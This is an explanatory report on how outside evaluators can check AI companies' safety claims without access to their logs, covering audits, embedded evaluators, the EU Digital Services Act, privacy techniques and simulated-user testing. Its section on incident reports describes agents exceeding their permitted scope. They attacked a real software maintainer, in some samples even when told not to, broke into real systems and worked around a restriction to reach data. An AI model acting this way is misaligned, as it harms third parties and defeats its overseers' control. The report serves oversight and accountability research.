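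Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At AI Assurance Level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. The researchers recommend that the leading developers soon move to Level 2, where auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

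Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An auditor with a model's weights has AL3 access but may still rely on the company's word that customers use the same model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, among other things. Their list does not mention customers' conversations, although their proposed audits would cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, and conversations would be the most direct evidence of both.

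### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant to study that material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

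METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can't block them and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives as examples customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

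OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. The programme that followed looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each working on site within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining how models behave during training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

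The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding that a company's tests are unreliable, since customers may be relying on those tests.

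Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent a definite finding.

Limiting the records an evaluator may see can hide more than redacting its report, because readers can tell that a redacted report is missing something but won't know about records the evaluator wasn't allowed to open. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. This largely solves the problem if Apollo knows what it wasn't shown.

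None of these arrangements makes an evaluation fully independent. METR controls its methods and mostly controls what it publishes, but Anthropic grants the access and could presumably end it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what a reader can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

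METR received measurements from several stages of training, figures for computing power, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR's description of these data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not mention customers' conversations, which the question didn't require.

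*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore could not check the models' scores by repeating the tests.

The redaction terms for this assessment were broader than those Anthropic announced for the embedded team. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

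| METR's finding | Evidence METR had | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Scores for released and unreleased models | Scores of released models, and the trend METR drew through the published scores |
| Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The scores, internal measurements and interviews | The published part of the argument |
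| AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up | METR's judgement of all the evidence | Very little, since part of the evidence is secret and METR calls the estimate subjective |
| Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up | A private version of that report | The public wording, but not the private figures |

The 1.9 comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can judge that uncertainty for themselves, but outsiders have to trust the reported scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had made a single jump and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to sustain.

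Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference mattered because a doubling was close to Anthropic's warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

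Private access had also helped in the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used a model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Someone with only the published summary could have criticised the survey's small size but would have had trouble discovering the miscount.

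Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details could show other companies how to move faster. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since Anthropic has called for AI development to slow down. But it isn't a reason to withhold the evidence from everyone else. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. Either approach would let someone else check METR's reasoning without helping a competitor.

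Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. In her view, the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify a company's claims, and standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Other researchers need to see more of the evidence because evaluators of AI research have no broad agreement on how to read it, whereas financial auditors can keep a client's books private because their profession largely agrees on how to read them.

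### Access through the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA lets a regulator, instead of the company, decide who may study a service. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply through a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their study must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children.

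If the application succeeds, the regulator requires the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator then decides. Researchers have been able to use this route since October 29, 2025. Under a separate paragraph, 40(12), companies must let researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, collect data that is already public on the service.

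Article 40 covers chatbots that are part of a designated service, such as Grok on the social network X and the AI answers in Google Search. A standalone chatbot needs its own designation. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. If a designation covered only search, researchers might get the conversations in which ChatGPT looked something up but not those in which it gave comfort or advice without searching.

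The Commission has enforced the rule on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms barred them from collecting public posts automatically. X challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into how X managed the risk of Grok producing sexualised images of real people, but that case does not concern researchers' access.

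These cases would help someone who wants to study Grok's public replies. They don't establish that a researcher can obtain private conversations, which would require the vetted route and probably a secure environment. Like a health data permit, Article 40 doesn't preserve any logs.

### Studying conversations without exposing users

The strongest reason for refusing access to logs is that they contain other people's confidential information. Several techniques reduce how much of it is exposed, but each requires the outsider to trust someone.

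A secure room, like the environments planned for EU health data, suits questions that need a careful human reader, such as whether a reply made someone's delusion worse. A stranger still reads what users wrote, so the company should first remove names and offer only a random sample. The evaluator has to trust that the company loaded the whole sample and altered nothing relevant. If the company also checks what leaves the room, it could suppress an awkward result by citing privacy. A university or regulator would be a better choice to run the room.

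With provider-run queries, researchers write the questions and get answers through the company's software, without seeing the text of the conversations. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Each group chose its own questions and used a tool called Anthropic Insights to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

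The groups first ran their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and revised them after seeing the results. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions before the tool processed any Claude conversations. Because anyone can read WildChat, a researcher can also compare the tool's labels with the text and estimate how often the labels are wrong. The error rate may differ on Claude conversations, which the researchers can't read.

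A sample of 250,000 conversations is large enough to find fairly rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000, the sample should contain about 25. But the researchers must trust that Anthropic drew the sample fairly and ran the questions as written. The pilot also left out business and API customers, so nobody could have used it to study the bank's loan assistant.

Automated summaries can show what people do with a chatbot even when nobody knows what to ask. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an Anthropic system that works roughly like this:

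1. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that represent too few people and checks the rest for private information.
5. Analysts see only the groups that remain.

Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Anthropic says its own testing confirmed that the results contain no identifiable private information.

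The minimum group size protects users but limits what an evaluator can find. If Claude gave dangerous medical advice to six people in six different ways, they would probably not form a group large enough to appear. Clio is therefore better at showing common uses than rare failures. An outsider also has to trust Claude's summaries, and a model that made a factual error in a conversation may well miss it when summarising that conversation.

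Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single person from a published result. The company adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the procedure that produces the answer. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible answers S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

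When ε is small, the answer is almost equally likely whether or not the person used the service, so it reveals almost nothing about them.

Suppose 100 users had a seriously harmful conversation last month, and the company counts each user once. With ε = 1 and Laplace noise, a common type, the published number will be within about 3 of the truth 95% of the time. If the company counts conversations instead, and one person could account for 50 of them, it needs 50 times as much noise to hide that person. The 95% range then widens to about 150 in either direction, which makes the published number useless if the true total is near 100.

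Each additional question weakens the privacy protection. If researchers ask 100 questions and the total ε must stay at 1, each question gets an ε of 0.01, and the error for a count of users grows to about 300. Differential privacy therefore works well for a few questions about common events and badly for many questions about rare ones. Google researchers have built Urania, a system that produces summaries similar to Clio's with differential privacy. Outsiders still have to trust the company to use the real logs and add only the noise it describes, because they can't tell a falsified number from a noisy one.

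Cryptographic methods can reduce how much outsiders must trust the company. The company could publish a digest of its logs, run an agreed counting program, and issue a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the program produced the stated total from the records behind the digest, without revealing any of those records. Alternatively, the program could run in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), but the outsider must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

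Neither method shows that the company included every conversation, and a hash chain doesn't either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes these tools as still too inefficient for large computations and too burdensome to run reliably at scale. Proving a count of existing safety-filter results is far easier than proving that a language model correctly graded a million conversations.

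### Trade secrets, security and cost

Logs can also reveal how a company's model works. Log probabilities, for instance, can help someone infer parts of its architecture. A company can address this concern by having evaluators work on site under a confidentiality agreement, or by sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the team. The concern is reasonable for the training measurements METR studied, but much weaker for a failure rate.

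Evaluators' own security can fail too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses. An organisation that held a million private conversations would attract more determined attackers. This risk is a good reason to leave the data with the company and give evaluators temporary accounts that open only the files they need, rather than to refuse access altogether.

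Providing access also takes staff time, since someone must prepare the data, answer questions and check drafts for secrets. *Expanding External Access* suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Fifteen interviews in eleven weeks is a small demand on a company of Anthropic's size. A start-up with ten employees has a better case for refusing, but it could still supply a random sample and a total.

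### Keeping the evaluator's tests private

Evaluators also have information to keep secret from companies, such as the test questions that the ARC Prize Foundation refused to expose to Anthropic. A company that learns the questions can train a model to answer them. The European Commission can order a company to stop logging the Commission's tests, but a private evaluator has to negotiate for the same protection.

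Working inside the company can make it harder for evaluators to keep their suspicions private. METR's team uses laptops issued by Anthropic, so the company could in principle see which files they open and infer what they suspect. The agreement for an embedded team should specify who may read its access records. Anthropic needs some record in case somebody leaks a document, but its security staff can keep it without showing it to the people being assessed.

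Zero data retention protects a test if the evaluator trusts the company to delete the questions. A secure enclave requires less trust, because the evaluator sends encrypted questions, the company supplies an encrypted model, and only the enclave can read both. The evaluator gets the score without seeing the weights, and the company never sees the questions. The non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, using public stand-ins for the secret model and questions. The same arrangement is much harder to set up for a leading model, because the model needs many processors working together.

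Secrecy also makes it harder for the company to challenge an unfair test. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the questions before the test begins. If the company disputes the result, the evaluator can show it the questions in confidence, and the company can check them against the hash to confirm that nobody changed them. The evaluator can also publish a few sample questions immediately and the rest when it stops using them, so that other researchers can judge the test's quality.

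## What evaluators can learn when logs are withheld

When a company refuses to share its logs, evaluators can still test its product, ask users for their own conversations and study what others have published. These methods can show that a kind of failure exists, and sometimes how it develops. They provide much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because evaluators can't tell how the conversations they have compare with the rest.

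### Scripted tests and simulated users

The simplest substitute for logs is a fixed list of questions. In a study published in August 2025, McBain and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, sent 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had sorted the questions by how risky a direct answer would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they were inconsistent on questions of medium risk, which a log with a single reply to each question would not have revealed.

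People in distress rarely ask a single clear question and leave, so researchers test longer exchanges by having a language model play the user and answer each reply. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes such tests on three medical triage chatbots, which assess how urgently someone needs care. The testers needed only each chatbot's WhatsApp number, and the simulated patient could send up to 10 messages. In one type of failure, the chatbot correctly treated a case as an emergency but withdrew its advice after the patient played down the symptom without adding any medical information.

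Testing through the live number covers the whole product, including any system prompt and filters, whereas an API test may reach only the model. But these chatbots could pass a conversation to a clinician, so an outsider who tested one without warning might send false emergencies to busy staff. The evaluator should arrange for someone at the clinic to intercept them.

Simulation also allows controlled comparisons that would be hard to find in logs. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how chatbots respond after a user has had a mental health crisis. It runs 14,256 simulations, combining 1,584 invented people with three kinds of crisis and three versions of each conversation. In one version, the user has a crisis after 30 sessions and never mentions it again. In another, the user explicitly brings it up again, and in the third there is no crisis. Comparing the versions can show whether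 the chatbot takes an earlier crisis into account when the user later seems well.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests nine chatbots with 30 simulated user profiles, which combine five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational intentions. The results don't give a failure rate for real users, because the simulated users are approximations written by a language model and not calibrated against real patients. The test also gives each profile similar weight, although some may be thousands of times as common as others.

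Suppose the profiles covered everyone who uses a chatbot. If wᵢ is the share of real conversations that fit profile i, and fᵢ is the chatbot's failure rate with that profile, the overall failure rate is

r = Σ wᵢfᵢ

A simulation can estimate how often a chatbot fails with each profile (fᵢ), but not what share of real conversations fits that profile (wᵢ). If a chatbot fails in half its conversations with one of 30 profiles and never with the others, the unweighted average is about 1.7%. But if only 1 in 10,000 real conversations fits that one profile, the true failure rate is 0.005%. The evaluator should therefore publish the result for each profile and leave out the average.

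Even the result for a single profile depends on how well the model imitates a person. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclose more than real ones, are easier to satisfy and give more positive feedback. Tests that rely on simulated users may therefore make chatbots look better than they are. Choosing unusually vulnerable profiles may make them look worse, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

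### Conversations that users donate

Users can export their conversations and give them to researchers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers recruited participants through a survey, public announcements and a support group, and some had already appeared in the news.

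The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used a language model to check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

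These findings are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes behave this way over thousands of messages with people who are losing touch with reality. They can't be used to estimate how many users this happens to, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

The percentages are also easy to misread. The participants' logs averaged about 20,600 messages each, so one person with an exceptionally long log can change the totals a lot. Claims of sentience appeared much more often in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues note that the claims could be a cause or a result of the length. The study also has no comparison group. Logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm would provide one, though volunteers might still differ from everyone else.

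A written account can cover what a transcript leaves out, such as a hospital stay or a lost job. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of harm, and rates delusions as present in 102 of them (55%). That percentage applies only to the reports, and the share among all users, or even among harmed users, could be different. Second-hand reports can also lead to double counting, for example if a man and his sister both describe his breakdown. Lin and colleagues describe the same weakness in US crash reports for automated cars, where several reports may concern one crash.

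To protect privacy, the researchers have not published the text of these reports. Others can request the coded data, subject to approval and a data-use agreement. Privacy is a good reason for caution, and it is also the reason AI companies give. Donation therefore moves the record from a company to a university, which has less stake in the result, but other researchers still need permission to check it.

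Donated conversations often involve models that companies have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore uses transcripts of delusional conversations from 18 users to test newer models. It has a current model write the next reply to each of 589 different conversation histories and compares that reply with the original. Current chatbots still showed behaviours typical of these conversations. The test can't show whether a current model would have let the conversation reach that point, because an older model wrote the earlier replies.

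### Public collections and shared links

For several years, researchers without log access relied on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models from a website where people tried out and compared chatbots. WildChat, released in 2024, initially contained about a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations.

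Users' consent makes these collections more defensible than most, and anyone can recheck a study that uses them. But their users were unusual. The LMSYS researchers said most of their users were probably hobbyists and researchers. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they asked, and automated filters flagged about a tenth of its users' messages as toxic. Researchers therefore can't use WildChat to establish what share of ChatGPT's users ask for something toxic. People also used WildChat's models through the collectors' own website, without ChatGPT's memory or other features.

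The age of these datasets is now a bigger problem, because most of the original conversations are with models such as GPT-3.5, which people used very differently from today's agents. In 2025 WildChat expanded to 4.8 million conversations, including some with OpenAI's early reasoning models, and the comparison website released about 140,000 newer conversations. These datasets are still useful for trying out a method before applying it to private data. The outside groups that studied Claude conversations used WildChat this way.

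Other conversations became public because users created links to share them. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Their users had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, though some had probably not understood what this meant. OpenAI quickly removed the option. The next month, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button did not warn users that their chats could appear in search results.

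In November 2025, The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shared links and the Internet Archive had preserved. It found that ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" almost ten times as often as with "no". This is worth following up, but people probably share conversations that pleased, amused or impressed them, so agreement may be more common in shared chats than in others.

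Someone who sends a friend a link to a chat hasn't agreed to take part in research. Researchers can reply that the text is already public and that studying it may protect other users. That argument is reasonable for counting words across thousands of chats but weak for publishing a new copy of them, because the copy would survive after a user deleted the link. Researchers who use these chats should remove names and delete any conversation when its user asks. They should also paraphrase sensitive passages, because a search engine can trace an exact quotation.

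### Figures that companies publish about their own logs

Unlike these researchers, companies can draw a random sample from all their traffic. In September 2025, economists at OpenAI and elsewhere published *How People Use ChatGPT*, based on more than a million conversations. They classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Earlier that year, Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning people wanted emotional support, advice or companionship. In the Washington Post's sample of shared links, about 10% of conversations involved emotions.

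The OpenAI and Anthropic studies are good evidence that emotional conversations are a small share of each service's use, though a small share of a very large service can still be a lot of people. The studies can't show whether people confide in Claude more than in ChatGPT, because OpenAI counted messages, Anthropic counted conversations, and each used its own definition. OpenAI's study also left out some users, including those under 18 and those who had not allowed the company to train on their data.

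OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in crisis attracted more attention. Besides its estimate for psychosis and mania, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

Journalists used OpenAI's percentages to calculate numbers of people. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied the 0.07% for psychosis and mania by 800 million weekly users, a figure Sam Altman had given separately. It described the resulting 560,000 people as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. But OpenAI had counted people who showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they were using ChatGPT for, and had not estimated how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

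To check the 0.15% figure, an outsider would first need OpenAI's full definition of a sign of suicidal planning, the week it studied, the number of users that week and the rules for leaving anyone out. The next step is to find out how reliable OpenAI's classifier is. If the classifier flags a share F of users, its precision P is the proportion of flagged users who really show the signs, and its recall R is the proportion of all such users whom it flags. The true share is then

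F × P / R

OpenAI discusses the trade-off between precision and recall but gives none of these three values. The table shows how much they matter in a hypothetical case where the classifier flags 0.20% of users.

| Precision | Recall | True share of users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 30% | 90% | 0.07% | About 530,000 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.40% | 3.2 million |

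An auditor could estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged cases, but estimating recall requires finding people the classifier missed. In the first row of the table, they make up about 1 in 2,000 users, so finding 100 of them in a random sample would mean reviewing a week of conversations from about 200,000 people. Over-sampling with a second, looser filter would reduce that number, but the auditor would still need access to OpenAI's records, which an ordinary account does not provide.

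The figures on ChatGPT's own behaviour are even harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, for example, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also set its own standard for a satisfactory reply, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

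OpenAI also reported that the new model met its standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous model. These scores are useful for comparing the two models on the same test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests use deliberately hard cases, whose error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million users therefore wouldn't show how many people get a bad reply each week.

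### When a company withdraws access: CrowdTangle

A company can also stop providing data that researchers have come to depend on. CrowdTangle tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram and how many people reacted to them. Facebook bought it in 2016 and gave newsrooms and researchers free access. In 2020 a New York Times journalist used it to publish daily lists of the best-performing links on Facebook, many of them from right-wing commentators. Facebook objected, fairly, that reactions don't show how many people saw a post.

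In August 2021 Facebook began publishing a report on the most widely viewed content on its platform. The New York Times then revealed that the company had held back an earlier edition, in which the most viewed link was a story about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination. Facebook released that edition the next day. Accurate figures can therefore still mislead if a company sees them before deciding which ones to publish.

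Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the new report's numbers didn't match a dataset that Facebook had given academics. Facebook had mistakenly left about half its US users out of that dataset, and Giglietto could find the error only because he had two sources to compare.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, during a year of many elections. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but researchers must apply for access, and most news organisations don't qualify. The European Commission had opened an investigation into Meta in April, partly because the company was withdrawing CrowdTangle without an adequate substitute. In response, Meta kept public election dashboards running for the European Parliament vote in June.

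Most of the evidence that the closure damaged research comes from researchers' own accounts of projects they had to abandon or redesign. A better measurement exists for Twitter, which ended free access to its data in 2023. Murtfeldt and colleagues counted 27,453 studies that had used Twitter data since 2006. The annual count rose every year until 2023, when it fell by 13%. They expected a further decline because many of the studies published that year relied on data collected before the change.

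CrowdTangle covered posts that were already public, so privacy was a much weaker reason for closing it than for withholding chat logs. But evaluators who depend on a company's own tool for studying conversations also risk losing access. They should save their questions, results and error checks as they go, as far as the terms allow, so that a later team can at least repeat the study on other data.

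### Two kinds of incident report

In 2026 several organisations reported that AI agents had acted against real people or systems without permission. How much each organisation could explain depended partly on who held the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own transcripts because it was running the test.

AISI was measuring how well models could attack a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43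 runs overall.

This failure rate, about 21%, is calculated from a known total, but it applies only to that test. AISI set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not finish the task without exceeding its scope. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI could also find out what the model would have done in other circumstances. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, returned the model to a point just before its most serious action, an attack on the maintainer of a software project. They edited the summary of its earlier work and let it continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model still attacked in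 every sample. When asked directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and two other models in none. The incident was therefore not limited to one setup, which a transcript alone couldn't have shown. Newer Claude models rarely or never did this, but they more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not say whether they were really safer.

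Besides transcripts, AISI needed access to each model's full reasoning for the replay, and it had to run the models without cyber filters, which an ordinary customer can't do. It lacked information about how the developers had trained the models, so its proposed cause, that training had favoured completing tasks, is only a hypothesis. AISI also has its own reputation to protect, since it had left the internet connection open. It reduced this concern by letting a few Anthropic researchers read the unredacted transcripts and by arranging for METR to review them.

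Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, gives readers much less to check. It describes four kinds of model behaviour on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to keep the details from the public, but not from an outside evaluator bound by confidentiality.

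In one case, someone other than Anthropic also had a record. *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026) reports that an AI program submitted a false tip to the city's police on July 18. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). A website that deletes its server logs after 30 days would by then have had nothing left to compare with Anthropic's account.

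A company can also miss incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says that the company began reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

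Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the method. A search that misses about half of all incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. An outside evaluator could test the method better by hiding a few hundred realistic invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

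A company that holds the only record of an incident could make its account easier to check by stating which transcripts it searched, how and when it searched them, and the date it told each affected organisation. It could also do as AISI did and let an outside body read the transcripts and rerun the model.

### Reporting an evaluation made without logs

Someone who evaluates a system without its logs should report the missing records as carefully as the findings. Otherwise readers may take a result from volunteers or simulations for a measurement of normal use. The report should include:

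- the claim under evaluation, and the product, dates and users it covers
- each record the evaluator requested, with the date and the company that received the request
- the company's answer to each request, with its reasons
- where the evaluator's own conversations came from, and who might be missing from them
- the range of failure rates that the evidence allows
- anything the company paid for, reviewed or asked the evaluator to remove

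The second and third items need precise wording because a company may have refused to share a record, deleted it on schedule, never made it, or not replied, and readers should judge these differently. Withholding records to protect patients' conversations is not evidence that a company has something to hide, and a company with zero data retention may have no records to share. But privacy is a weak reason for refusing to state even the total number of conversations.

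Suppose an evaluator asks a company for its total number of conversations in March and a random sample of 3,000. The company gives the total, one million, but refuses the sample on privacy grounds. Users then donate 400 of that month's conversations, and the evaluator confirms failures in 40.

The donated conversations include 40 failures and 360 sound conversations, and the other 999,600 are unknown. As with withheld records, the failure rate in March could therefore be anywhere from 0.004% to 99.96%. The evaluator shouldn't report it as 10%, since the donors may have come forward because something went wrong. If the company had also withheld the total, the evaluator could say only that at least 40 failures occurred.

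This range is wide but accurate, and the evaluator can narrow it by adding assumptions, as long as the report states them. For example, if donors were at least as likely as other users to have experienced a failure, the rate for all users was probably no higher than about 10%, allowing for chance. Readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider range. Results from scripted tests describe a different set of conversations, so they belong in a separate paragraph with the number of attempts and the exact prompts.

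If the company reads a draft and replies that failures are much rarer than the report suggests, the evaluator can print that reply and name the record that could support it, which in this example is the random sample the company refused to provide.
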